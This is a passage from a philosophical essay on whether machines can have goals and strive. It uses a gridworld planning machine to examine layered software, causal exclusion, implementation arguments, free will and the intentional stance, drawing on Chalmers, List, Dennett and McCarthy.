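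Suppose the first successful run ends with a move up from (5,4). The number for that move rises from 0 to 0.5. If the next run passes from (4,4) to (5,4), the number for moving right from (4,4) rises to half of 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. Over successive runs, the effect of the reward spreads backwards from the goal. If the learner keeps trying every move now and then, the highest number on each square approaches 0.9^(d − 1), where d is the square's distance from the goal. This limit is 1 at (5,4), 0.81 at (3,4) and about 0.48 at (1,1). A machine that always picks the move with the highest number then takes one of the eight-move routes.

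These numbers contain the same information about distance as the planning machine's, but the learner cannot recalculate them from a map. If someone puts walls on (4,4) and (4,5) after training stops, the old numbers still send the machine right or up from (3,4), and it gets stuck. To send it to (5,1) instead, a programmer has to move the reward and let it learn again. As with the relays of Shannon's mouse, no single entry in the table represents the goal, (5,5), but the entries together lead the machine there.

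In a neural network the goal is usually even harder to locate. The network calculates its preferences from many weights, which are adjustable numbers, and each weight can affect its choices on many squares, so a programmer generally cannot find one weight that holds the goal and change it. Training might produce an internal state that represents the network's goal, but researchers have to look for it by experiment. However, a programmer can instead give a network the coordinates of the goal square as part of its input and reward it for reaching whichever square they specify. The network then learns how to reach goals, while the goal itself remains as easy to read and change as the planning machine's.

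The simple learner clearly strives in the weak sense, at least while the grid stays the same. It strives in the middle sense only if a whole table of preferences can count as a state that represents the goal. Counting it as one would be generous, because nobody can change the goal in the table without also changing the means of reaching it.

### Layers without a goal and a goal without layers

Adding layers of software is not enough to produce a goal. A household budget spreadsheet has at least as many layers under it as the planning machine. Its formulas run inside an application, the application runs on an operating system, and so on down to the gates. But if the household spends more than it earns, the spreadsheet displays a negative number and does nothing to bring that number back to zero.

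Many spreadsheet programs also have a command called Goal Seek. The user chooses a target value for one cell, and the program repeatedly changes another cell until the first one reaches the target. The command runs on the same stack as before and adds a stored target, a comparison and repeated correction.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) describes a mind as having five levels, from code through senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation. He argues that people are intelligent because they have particular parts that do the right things, not because they have many interacting parts, and he calls complexity for its own sake "worse than useless". He also notes that knowing a bicycle consists of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to build one out of atoms.

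Yudkowsky's account of what a mind needs is more useful here than his list of levels. He says a mind's internal model should match the world, predict what will happen and let the mind choose between actions by their results. In its fullest form, the model should also let the mind reason backwards from an image of the desired outcome to the actions needed. The planning machine meets all these conditions on its tiny grid. It reasons backwards by starting its search from the goal. Meeting these conditions does not make the machine intelligent in Yudkowsky's sense, because he had human intelligence in mind, but they describe the organisation that the budget spreadsheet lacks.

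Engineers could also build the planning machine without software, using a board of 25 circuits, one for each square, each with a switch that turns its square into a wall. A circuit comes on one clock tick after the first of its neighbours does, unless its wall switch is set. Six more switches hold the goal in binary and determine which circuit comes on first. With the goal at (5,5) and all five walls in place, the signal reaches (3,3) after four ticks and (3,4) after five. A motor then moves the machine towards whichever neighbour came on earliest, and the board starts again whenever a switch changes. This machine has no instructions, language or compiler, but it makes the same ten moves as the version with software and responds to a new goal in the same way.

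Software layers are therefore not necessary for striving in the middle sense. The board is still organised, because its switches stand for a square and their settings determine the route. Premise 2, that some arrangements of layers represent an end and correct for disturbance, is true because of how the layers are arranged.

Software layers add the ability to build and change such arrangements. The board can only find routes on a grid of 25 squares. A general-purpose computer can run the planning program and then a chess program on the same gates, and its programmers can improve the search without redesigning a circuit. Hardly anyone could design a chess program gate by gate, so in practice machines with complicated goals have software layers, though a simple goal doesn't require them.

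### Bennett's objection

When a wall appears, only the planning machine's map and route change. Its search method, language and gates stay the same. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, regards this as a general weakness of computers. He treats intelligence as the ability to adapt, and argues that AI rests on a static stack that "only adapts at high levels of abstraction", like an inflexible bureaucracy. Living things, he argues, adapt at every level, down to their cells.

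His doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), uses a typical machine-learning system as an example. The model runs on top of a library of ready-made code, which runs on CUDA (software for programming graphics processors), which runs on a graphics processor. Training adjusts the model's parameters but not the layers beneath it. Bennett contrasts this with the system that first produced the model, which included a person who could invent new mathematics if existing mathematics didn't suit the task.

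Bennett supports the argument with a theorem called the Law of the Stack. He defines a policy as a constraint on what a system does, and calls it weak if it leaves many possibilities open. The possibilities that one layer leaves open form the vocabulary of the layer above. The theorem implies that giving a layer more room for weak policies requires a weaker policy in the layer below. Bennett states this informally as adaptability at higher levels implying adaptability at lower levels.

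That interpretation seems to go further than the theorem. A layer can allow many different behaviours in the layer above it without changing itself. A general-purpose processor, for example, has fixed circuits but can run any program that fits in its memory. Similarly, the planning machine can find new routes because the gates below it allow many behaviours, and the gates don't have to adapt too.

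Bennett also argues that lower layers that adapt to the task make learning more efficient. That is plausible, but his experiments do not test it. They compare two ways of choosing a rule from examples of binary arithmetic. With 14 examples of addition, the least restrictive rule generalised fully in 68 per cent of trials and the shortest rule in 24 per cent. This is some evidence for preferring the least restrictive rule, but nothing beneath the program adapted in either case. He also cites Khajehnejad and colleagues (2024), who compared living neurons with deep reinforcement learning in a simulated game, as evidence that biological systems learn from far fewer examples. Even if they do, the comparison cannot show that adaptive lower layers are the reason, because neurons differ from computers in many other ways.

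The claim that only the top layer adapts also oversimplifies how computers work. Many processors use a jump's past outcomes to predict which way it will go next, and some language systems recompile the busiest parts of a program while it runs. But engineers design these adaptations to make the program run faster without changing its results. A more recent abstract of *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* seems right in its more careful claim that AI "typically" relies on stacks whose lower layers are fixed during deployment.

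*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) offers a useful measure of this, a system's adaptive range, which is the set of levels at which the system can adapt without human intervention. The paper's levels are levels of design decisions, but the idea also applies to the planning machine. The machine revises its map and its route, but not its goal, its method of search or its circuits. A living mouse can find a new way round an obstacle too, but it can also grow stronger from the exercise. It can heal a cut foot, whereas the planning machine may stop for good if one of its gates burns out.

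Bennett is therefore right that computers usually cope with a narrower range of disturbances than animals do. Since persistence comes in degrees, this makes the planning machine a poorer example of striving, but it does not show that the machine has no goal. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) gives another reason not to draw that stronger conclusion. It argues that engineers should look to biology for the computations that make a system adaptive. Evolution can implement these computations in a nervous system or a single cell, so a machine does not have to resemble a brain to adapt.

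One advantage of fixed lower layers is that a programmer can redirect the planning machine by changing one bit, because those layers always treat that bit the same way. If the gates adjusted their own behaviour, the same six bits might stop standing for (5,5). Bodies face a similar problem, since cells can become cancerous when they lose contact with the rest of the organism. Bennett thinks similar failures occur when a collective constrains its parts too tightly, and recommends giving the parts more freedom. The planning machine's gates have no such freedom, which is why its programmer can rely on them.

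## Whether software levels are real and can cause anything

Anyone who says that a new goal made the planning machine go down instead of up assumes that the machine really contains a goal, and that the goal affects movements that the hardware already seems to account for completely. Philosophers have attacked both assumptions. Some would add that a deterministic machine has no alternatives, so its search for a route cannot select anything.

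### A rock that runs every program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary rock implements every finite-state automaton. A finite-state automaton is a simple abstract machine that a table of states fully describes, like Turing's clicking wheel. If Putnam was right, we learn nothing about a physical machine from knowing that it implements one. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) explains the argument and why he thinks it fails.

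Putnam's example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He considers a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering the rock, so it is never in the same total physical state twice. Putnam lets A stand for all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and B for all those in the other three. The rock then goes through the same sequence as the automaton, ABABABA. In the same way, someone could match nine minutes of the rock's existence to the nine squares that the planning machine occupies on its way from (1,1) to (5,5). In 1990, the philosopher John Searle similarly argued that his wall was, under the right interpretation, running the word processor WordStar.

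Chalmers replies that running a program takes more than passing through the right sequence of states once. Each line of an automaton's table specifies what would follow a given state, whether or not that state ever occurs. The rock doesn't meet this requirement even for the states that did occur, because if a cloud had covered the sun at 12:04, the rock might have gone into a state that Putnam's scheme doesn't include. It also doesn't meet it for states that didn't occur. If someone puts a wall on (4,4), the planning machine changes its map and takes another route, but nothing about the rock corresponds to the new wall or route.

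Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument as far as he can. He supposes the rock contains a clock, which makes the sequence reliable, and a dial that stays where it is set, which supplies extra states for the unused lines of the table. He proves that anything with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. But he concludes only that such automata are trivial, since each can follow just one path from any starting state. The planning machine is not one of these automata, because its next state depends on what its camera detects.

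Adding input doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a device gives the right responses, has a dial, and records all its inputs. It is then in a different state after every history of inputs, so an interpreter can label its states to match any automaton with the same responses. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero. With a dial and a record of inputs, it counts as testing whether numbers are prime and then outputting zero in either case. This is a serious problem for striving in the middle sense, which depends on what happens inside a machine. By the same reasoning, a device that looked up its moves in a huge list would count as using a stored goal to search for a route.

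Chalmers solves this by describing a computation in terms of its parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state consists of several values, each held in its own region of the machine, and the rules specify what follows every combination of values. The planning machine has such parts because it stores its map, position and goal separately. If someone changes the goal but not the map, the machine must do what the search would do with the new goal and the same map. A device could fake this only if each of its parts recorded the past states of all the others. With three parts, the device would triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps.

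Chalmers admits that such a device is logically possible, and that he has not found the further condition that would exclude it. He also suspects that his requirement of a separate region for each part is too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory. But neither problem implies that a real rock or wall is a planning machine.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited period any open system implements the trace of a program's run, meaning the states the program goes through on that occasion. Some philosophers think that a trace might be enough for conscious experience, because they doubt that an unused connection in a brain or computer could affect what it experiences at the time. But a trace cannot be enough for striving, because persistence depends on what a system would do if something got in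 its way, and the trace of an undisturbed run doesn't determine that.

Every physical system implements many automata, including a trivial one with a single state, so observers can still choose the description that suits their purpose. But Chalmers points out that whether a system fits a given description is an objective matter.

### The exclusion argument

Even if the machine really runs a planning program, its stored goal might have no effects. The philosopher of mind Jaegwon Kim is the best-known defender of an argument that mental states have no effects unless they are identical with physical states. Applied to the planning machine, the argument goes as follows.

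1. The stored goal is not identical with any particular hardware state, because relays, gears or chips could all hold it.
2. The goal cannot change unless something in the hardware changes.
3. For every movement of the machine, there is a hardware state that is sufficient to cause it.
4. If a hardware state is sufficient to cause a movement, nothing distinct that depends on that state, in the way the goal does, also causes the movement.
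5. Therefore the goal causes none of the machine's movements.

The first three steps describe how software relates to hardware, and anyone who thinks that layers run wholly on deterministic parts should accept them. The fourth is an instance of what philosophers call the exclusion principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives a simpler version, that an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause. The principle is appealing because, once an engineer has traced a movement back through the motor and the relays, adding the goal as a cause looks like counting one cause twice. If the conclusion is true, the number in the planning machine's store does not cause any of the machine's movements.

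List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the fourth step. They argue that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect, and that a sufficient condition may fail to do this. On their account, F makes a difference to G if two counterfactuals (statements about what would happen under certain conditions) are true:

- If F were present, G would be present.
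- If F were absent, G would be absent.

Both concern the situations most similar to the actual one. The first must also hold when minor details vary, so the presence of both F and G is not enough to make it true.

List and Menzies borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things pecks at a crimson target. The target's being crimson is sufficient for the peck, but it fails the second test because the pigeon would still have pecked at another shade of red. The target's being red passes both tests, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a target of any other color.

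List and Menzies make the same point about an experiment by Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech, who recorded the firing of individual neurons in monkeys' brains. A program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The program used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing produce the same average. If one exact sequence had not occurred, another would probably have realised the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the same target. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the exact sequence of firing, caused the reach.

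### Changing the goal and changing the relay

The same test applies to the planning machine at (5,4) on the original grid. Suppose its stored goal is (5,5) and the only alternative considered is (5,1). The machine goes up if the stored goal is (5,5) and down if it is not. Both counterfactuals are true, so the stored goal makes a difference to the move.

The hardware state that Kim would name as the cause is much more specific, since it includes the exact temperature of each relay and the exact pressure on its contacts. If the relays had not been in exactly that state, they would most likely have been in a slightly different one that stored the same number, and the machine would still have gone up. It would also have gone up if an engineer had replaced a relay with a two-position gear that held the same bit. The exact hardware state is therefore sufficient for the move, but it fails the second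 test.

List and Menzies call a causal relation "realization-insensitive" if the effect would still occur after small changes in how the hardware realises the cause. They prove that in such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which is the opposite of what Kim argued.

This result depends on how we describe the hardware. The two goals differ in only one bit, which corresponds to a closed relay in a machine built of relays. If this relay were open, the stored goal would be (5,1) and the machine would go down. So the relay being closed also makes a difference, unless the most similar alternatives include a gear doing the same job. List and Menzies allow higher-level and lower-level causes to coexist in some systems, and premise 3 of the argument for striving machines only requires the goal to be a cause of the move, not the sole cause.

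Hardware can also keep the goal from causing the machine's movement. Suppose a worn relay counts as closed whether its contacts touch lightly or firmly, but the motor starts only when they touch firmly. The machine can then store the goal (5,5) without moving. The firm contact, rather than the stored goal, makes the difference to whether it moves. Whether a software state causes anything therefore depends on the particular machine, and an engineer can find out by changing one thing at a time.

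In *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), a Nautilus interview, List accepted a comparison that his interviewer, George Musser, proposed. A switch with two settings, Paddington and St Pancras, can control where a taxi goes. So can a dial so sensitive that a slight nudge changes the destination and another changes it back. Someone who wants to control the taxi should use the switch. A programmer who wants the planning machine to go somewhere else has a similar reason to change its goal rather than adjust individual voltages.

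Kim would not have accepted any of these answers. He held that causation is production, a stronger relation than dependence, and that the debate about mental causes concerns production. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is. If it only means that the effect reliably follows, then a man's taking contraceptive pills would wrongly count as the cause of his not becoming pregnant.

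Kim seems right that the stored number does not push the wheels in addition to the current, and that goals supply no extra force in a computer. But the argument for striving machines doesn't rely on an extra force, only on the difference between a number that guides the search and an idle one. Both are physical states, but only changing the first would send the machine somewhere else.

### Four hardware states and a fork

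Even when a goal makes a difference, the machine can make only one next move given its exact state and input. In the middle sense of striving, the goal must select the means, and selection seems to require more than one possibility. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) discusses the corresponding argument about people. If free action requires the ability to do otherwise, and determinism implies that nobody has that ability, then either determinism is false or nobody acts freely.

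One traditional reply is that a person "can do otherwise" if they would succeed by trying. List thinks this condition is too easy to meet, because someone with an obsession so deep that they could never try anything else would still count as able to do otherwise. He wants the alternatives to be possible outright, and looks for them at a higher level of description.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* on The Brains Blog, List concludes that a system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. He illustrates this with a diagram of a system that passes through six moments. A smaller version needs only four hardware states, h1 to h4. The system always goes left from h1 or h2 and right from h3 or h4, so the hardware is deterministic. A higher-level description groups all four states together as "standing at the fork". A system in this state may go left or right, and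 the higher-level description doesn't settle which.

Jesús Zamora objected, in a comment under The Brains Blog post, that this openness reflects only our ignorance. Two exact copies of a system, both in h1, will both go left, so the higher-level description is incomplete. A weather report also leaves out most of what the air molecules are doing, but that does not make the atmosphere free to choose between rain and sunshine.

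List replies that determinism at the higher level is defined by higher-level states alone, so facts about h1 cannot refute a claim about the fork. This is correct, but Zamora could accept the definition and still ask why it matters. List also describes an imaginary world with no lowest level, in which deterministic and indeterministic levels alternate forever, so no level could settle the question for all the others. But computers have a hardware level that engineers treat as deterministic, whatever lies beneath it.

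His better reply is that we should accept as real whatever our best explanations need. Meteorologists ignore individual molecules because they want to explain weather, and a complete list of molecules would not help them do that. List and Pivato (2014), in *Emergent Chance*, support this reply with a formal model in which higher-level chance differs from an observer's uncertainty. Others remain unconvinced. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, builds a probabilistic model on assumptions he thinks List is committed to. In that model, physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" in which physical detail affects what an agent can do.

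The ignorance objection is stronger for computers than for people. An engineer can read a computer's memory to see whether it is in h1 or h3. Engineers also design software layers so that forks like this do not occur. Any voltage within the permitted range counts as the same bit and leads to the same next step, so the planning machine's program is as deterministic as its circuits. Only the knowledge level has forks, such as the tie between two shortest routes at (1,4). The program breaks that tie by going right, so Zamora's diagnosis seems correct in this case.

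List's fork also fits awkwardly with the difference-making account. In the four-state example, the higher-level state is the same whether the system goes left or right. The hidden hardware detail makes the difference, so the same detail that allows for a fork also means that the higher level doesn't control which way the system goes. List could reply that the agent forms an intention at the fork, which then controls the movement, but this doesn't explain why the agent formed that intention and not the other.

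List (2025) answers a related worry in *Can AI systems have free will?* by distinguishing randomness from having options. He dislikes alcohol and predictably orders something else at restaurants, but he says he still chooses from everything on the menu. The planning machine has options in a similar sense. After the new walls appear, it can step from (3,4) to three free squares, and its search compares their distances from the goal. With a different goal, it might have stepped to another of them.

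List would not accept that as an account of free will, because he thinks free will is incompatible with determinism at the level of agency. But striving doesn't require free will. The person with the deep obsession cannot try anything else, yet may strive harder than anyone. A goal selects the means if the system compares several means and would have chosen a different one given a different goal, and a deterministic program can meet both conditions.

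### Which machines make choices

List sets three conditions for free will: a system must be an intentional agent, it must have alternative possibilities, and its intentional states must be the difference-making causes of its actions. An intentional agent acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved. The planning machine's map and stored goal seem to fit these definitions.

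List nevertheless does not attribute choice to simple machines. A chess computer can be described as considering the permitted moves and choosing the one that scores highest, but a deterministic rule that takes each position to the next would explain its play equally well without mentioning choice. A thermostat is also easy to explain as a mechanical device. He would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices explains it clearly better than any alternative.

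By this standard the planning machine probably makes no choices either, since a short description of its search explains every move. But List notes in a footnote that if the rule that takes each chess position to the next still has to refer to the scores, it may not have eliminated choice. The same may be true of the planning machine, because an engineer can call its goal "the number in this part of the store" but cannot explain its route without mentioning that number.

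A simple mechanical explanation also counts less against a goal than it may seem. List treats the success of agency-based explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. If a simpler explanation is available, that evidence is missing, but the stored goal still makes a difference to the route. His restriction is therefore a sensible caution about free will, but it does not show that the planning machine fails to strive in the middle sense.

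Frank Martela, a Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher, argued in 2025 that some existing systems pass List's test. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and "Spitenik", a fictional assassin drone, both of which run on large language models. He argued that the only workable way to explain their behaviour is to assume that they have goals, face alternatives and act on their intentions. He called this "functional free will" and distinguished it from a physical kind, in which intentions alter physical chains of causes.

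Spitenik is hypothetical, so it can show what the test implies but not whether a real machine passes it. The claim about Voyager depends on the word "only", because another explanation might also work. Martela describes such agents as combining a language model with units for memory, planning and execution, and one could try to explain their behavior by tracing information through those units. List objects to the distinction between functional and physical free will because it might make the functional kind seem inferior. He thinks that free will exists only at the level of agents. The difference-making account gives another reason to doubt the distinction, since changing an agent's goal changes what physically happens next.

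*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that List's three conditions describe only "functional autonomy", in which a system pursues fixed ends flexibly without human intervention. Strong free will would also require the ability to revise those ends in light of values, which the researchers think takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt. Moral responsibility would require still more. They warn that if people credit machines with free will, developers will be able to blame the machine for what it does.

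That danger may be real and is a reason to be careful about assigning blame, but it does not show that List's description is false. List also treats moral responsibility as a separate matter that requires a capacity for moral thought. The critique is wrong that he regards higher-level descriptions as merely convenient summaries, because he argues in his account of causal control that higher-level states are causes. The objection that the planning machine did not originate its own goal has more force, but it concerns ownership of the goal. Neither the weak nor the middle sense of striving requires a system to revise its goals.

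### What has the goal

If software states are causes, it matters whether the goal belongs to the device, the software, or the system they produce together. List finds it odd to suppose that a smartphone could acquire free will when someone installs an app. He attributes agency to the whole system, just as we say that a person, not their brain, decides to go for a walk.

Chalmers reaches a similar view by considering a computer that runs two programs at once. If both programs were complex enough to have minds, he would expect two minds in one machine, so he suggests attributing mental properties to the combination of a physical system and the automaton it implements. Goals raise the same issue more simply. Suppose one computer runs two copies of the planning program, each controlling its own counter, and one has the goal (5,5) while the other has the goal (5,1). Each running program has its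 own goal, rather than the computer having two conflicting goals. The parts of the hardware that carry out a program's search belong to the system that pursues that program's goal.

The hardware could even include a person. In Searle's 1980 thought experiment, a man in a room carries out a computer program by hand. Chalmers argues that this involves two systems, one in the man's brain and the other in the marks on paper that he updates. If the man carried out the planning program, the marks would include a goal square, and the counter would get round any wall to reach it, even if the man was thinking about something else.

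## Whether a goal is only an observer's description

People readily see goals, even where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one student described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described living things, usually people, and many told a story about a fight or a chase. The shapes had no goals, because the experimenters had moved them by hand between frames.

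Perhaps people say that a chess program is trying to win for the same reason. If so, its goal would be only their description of it. The number in the planning machine's store would not by itself show that the machine has a goal, since calling that number a goal could be part of the same habit.

### Balls, blocks and a laser

In *Intentions and Goals*, the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky suggested that people talk about objects as if they had goals because forces resemble goals. Both seem to aim in a certain direction, resist being deflected, and tend to last until their cause ends. So people say that a puzzle piece "doesn't want to fit in", although they know that it wants nothing.

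Minsky's *Intentions* compares a ball rolling down a slope with Builder, an imaginary agent that stacks blocks. The ball seems to try to get round whatever lies in its way. Builder only keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks, but it seems to want a tower because it takes back any block someone removes and rebuilds any tower someone knocks down. Minsky thought Builder would want a tower only if it also contained something like an image or description of one.

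Minsky used the name "difference-engine" for a mechanism that contains a description of a desired situation and keeps acting until the actual situation matches it. He based the idea on the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and two colleagues developed in 1957. In Minsky's simplified version, the program lists the differences between the present situation and the desired one, picks the most serious, and applies a technique for reducing it. If that makes things worse, the program goes back and tries another technique.

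Minsky nevertheless thought it futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything. He noted that the work of the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert lets one predict the ball's path exactly by treating it as a difference-engine that aims to lower its energy. Minsky concluded that the distinction exists only in some observer's mind. This fits badly with what he wrote about Builder. Whoever is watching, the General Problem Solver contains a description of the situation it is to bring about, while the ball contains no description of a low-energy state that anyone could find or alter.

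Scott Alexander's 2011 blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that moves forward, scans its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a certain threshold. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't minimising anything and only carries out its program, although an observer would conclude that it exists to get rid of blue objects. When a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot keeps firing at the hologram and ignores the projector. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, it shoots yellow objects and does nothing about the lens.

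The failures alone are weak evidence. A person who had never heard of holograms might shoot at one too, and a camera that showed nonexistent walls would make the planning machine take pointless detours. The program is better evidence because it contains a threshold and an instruction to fire, but no record of how much blue there is and nothing that compares ways of reducing it. The robot is therefore much like the reflex machine, and strives at most in the weak sense.

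### Three ways of predicting a machine

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that one can detect it only by using a particular strategy of prediction. He compared this strategy with two others.

- From the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner.
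- From the design stance, one assumes that the thing will work as its design requires. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, this no longer works and the predictor has to go back to physics.
- From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly.

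When new walls appear, an engineer can predict the planning machine's detour by tracing the currents through its relays, and a programmer can predict it by carrying out the search on paper. Someone who knows neither the circuits nor the program can make the same prediction in only a few seconds by reasoning from the goal and the walls.

With more complicated machines, there may be no practical alternative to assuming a goal when predicting what they will do. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, gives the example of Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, who played against the program AlphaGo. Lee could not base his predictions on how the program worked, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win. Bridewell adds that people use language about goals loosely when they explain the program's moves, and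 that this hides how little they have explained.

Dennett found that the intentional strategy, which predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, works at least a little on a great variety of things. For example, a clam that "believes" there is danger will keep its shell closed. An electrician told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path. Dennett thought it hopeless to separate things that really have beliefs and desires from things that are merely useful to treat that way. In his view, if the strategy reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, that is "all there is to being a true believer". Searle, by contrast, would call a thermostat's goals merely "as-if".

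### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs even to thermostats, partly, he admitted, to provoke. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold and off when it is a degree too hot. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heat is on.

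McCarthy considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Ascribing beliefs to one simple thermostat is barely useful, because anyone can learn how the device works. It is more useful for thermostats in general, because they measure temperature in many different ways but the same three beliefs and one goal fit them all.

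He also proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs. New beliefs should come from observation or follow from old ones, the set should be as consistent as possible, and the machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets account for the machine's behaviour and internal changes equally well, the smaller is better. By that rule a stone has no beliefs, because none are needed to account for it. Being complex does not make a machine easier to describe in this way. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* notes that cars are more complex than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car.

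McCarthy's most convincing example is a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer among many users. Suppose it will not run a user's program. Perhaps it believes that he has just had his turn, that he has used up his quota, or that his program needs something unavailable. McCarthy pointed out that an engineer can often test these hypotheses with surprisingly little knowledge of how the system works inside.

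He found another example in his own house. When it became too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold, or whether the furnace thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken; a stuck valve had kept a controller from turning off the hot water. He had used the language of belief to work out where to look for the fault, which is some evidence that it picks out real differences between states of the machine. But he would have looked in the same places if he had asked whether a sensor was giving the wrong reading.

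### Lecterns, thermostats and too many believers

If a thing has beliefs and desires whenever attributing them successfully predicts its behaviour, it is hard to name anything that lacks them. Dennett raised this problem with the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could correctly predict that the lectern will not move by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there.

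He replied that this gives us no predictive power we did not already have. We knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The same reply applies to marbles in bowls, since anyone who knows about gravity can predict what a marble will do without attributing a goal to it. It doesn't apply to thermostats, at least for people who don't know how they work.

Dennett accepted the thermostat as a very poor case of a believer, but he denied that it has beliefs about heat, because the same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to one of those instead. On his view, it can believe only that some unspecified thing is too high or too low.

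He then imagined engineers improving it. They give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel and buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without being reorganised internally. Eventually its states can in practice be interpreted in only one way, as being about the temperature of that room. Dennett concluded that his criterion, which seems to concern only behaviour, severely constrains what a genuine believer is like inside.

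The planning machine is a modest step in this direction. Its stored number stands for a square because a camera and motor connect it to the grid. If someone connected the same program to a crane, the number would stand for a place in a warehouse. But the program could not regulate a boiler without much rewriting.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggested a stricter rule, that we should attribute a goal to something only when the goal unites behaviors that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but saying that the animal wants food shows what they have in common. A simple thermostat doesn't qualify, because the bending of one metal strip explains everything it does.

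The rule is harder to apply to the planning machine. A unifying mechanism counts against a goal only if the explanation can leave the goal out. A single mechanism, the search, explains all the machine's detours, so one could argue that talk of goals adds no unity. But the search includes the number of the goal square, which any explanation of the machine's route must mention.

### Goals that vanish on inspection

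Many people feel that Builder's goal disappears once they know how Builder works. McCarthy's answer was that a useful concept "may seem to vanish if examined too closely" when it belongs to what he called an approximate theory. For example, he suggested that an action is deliberate if the agent would have acted differently with different intentions. This makes sense within a theory that treats intentions as one variable among several, because one can change them and keep everything else the same. It makes much less sense as a statement about the complete state of the world, because no single alternative world corresponds to that change.

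He illustrated the point with two ski instructors who disagree about why a pupil fell. One thinks the pupil should have bent his knees, and the other thinks he should have put his weight on the downhill ski. They watch a film of the fall and agree that the first was right. They can settle the question because they share a theory of skiing, and they don't have to describe an entire world in which the pupil did something else.

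McCarthy thought that such separate variables usually exist only in approximate models. But the planning machine's programmer built them into it by storing the map, the position and the goal separately, so anyone who examines the machine closely will find the goal. They would not find one in the blue-minimising robot, because its program has no variable for the amount of blue.

Knowing the mechanism can therefore be evidence for or against a goal, depending on what the mechanism is. The mere existence of a mechanism is not evidence either way. If it ruled out goals, people would also lose theirs once neuroscientists finished explaining the brain. A reader commenting on *To What Degree Do We Have Goals*, a later post in Alexander's series, made the related point that if human beings fail to meet some criterion for having goals, it is easy enough to discard the criterion.

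### Martians, dots and the Game of Life

McCarthy acknowledged that his reasons for ascribing beliefs were all "epistemological", meaning that they come from the limits of what people can find out and calculate. This invites the objection that a machine has a goal only for observers who know too little about it. The philosopher Robert Nozick put this objection to Dennett by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict people particle by particle, as a clever engineer can predict a thermostat. From the Martians' point of view, people would apparently have no beliefs or desires, and having them would be relative to the observer.

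Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. They might predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials a number to order 500 General Motors shares. But the broker could have placed the order with indefinitely many other movements, with the same effect on the market. Martians who did not see this would miss a real pattern. List and Menzies make a similar point about a monkey's neurons, whose exact firing could have varied without changing where the monkey reached.

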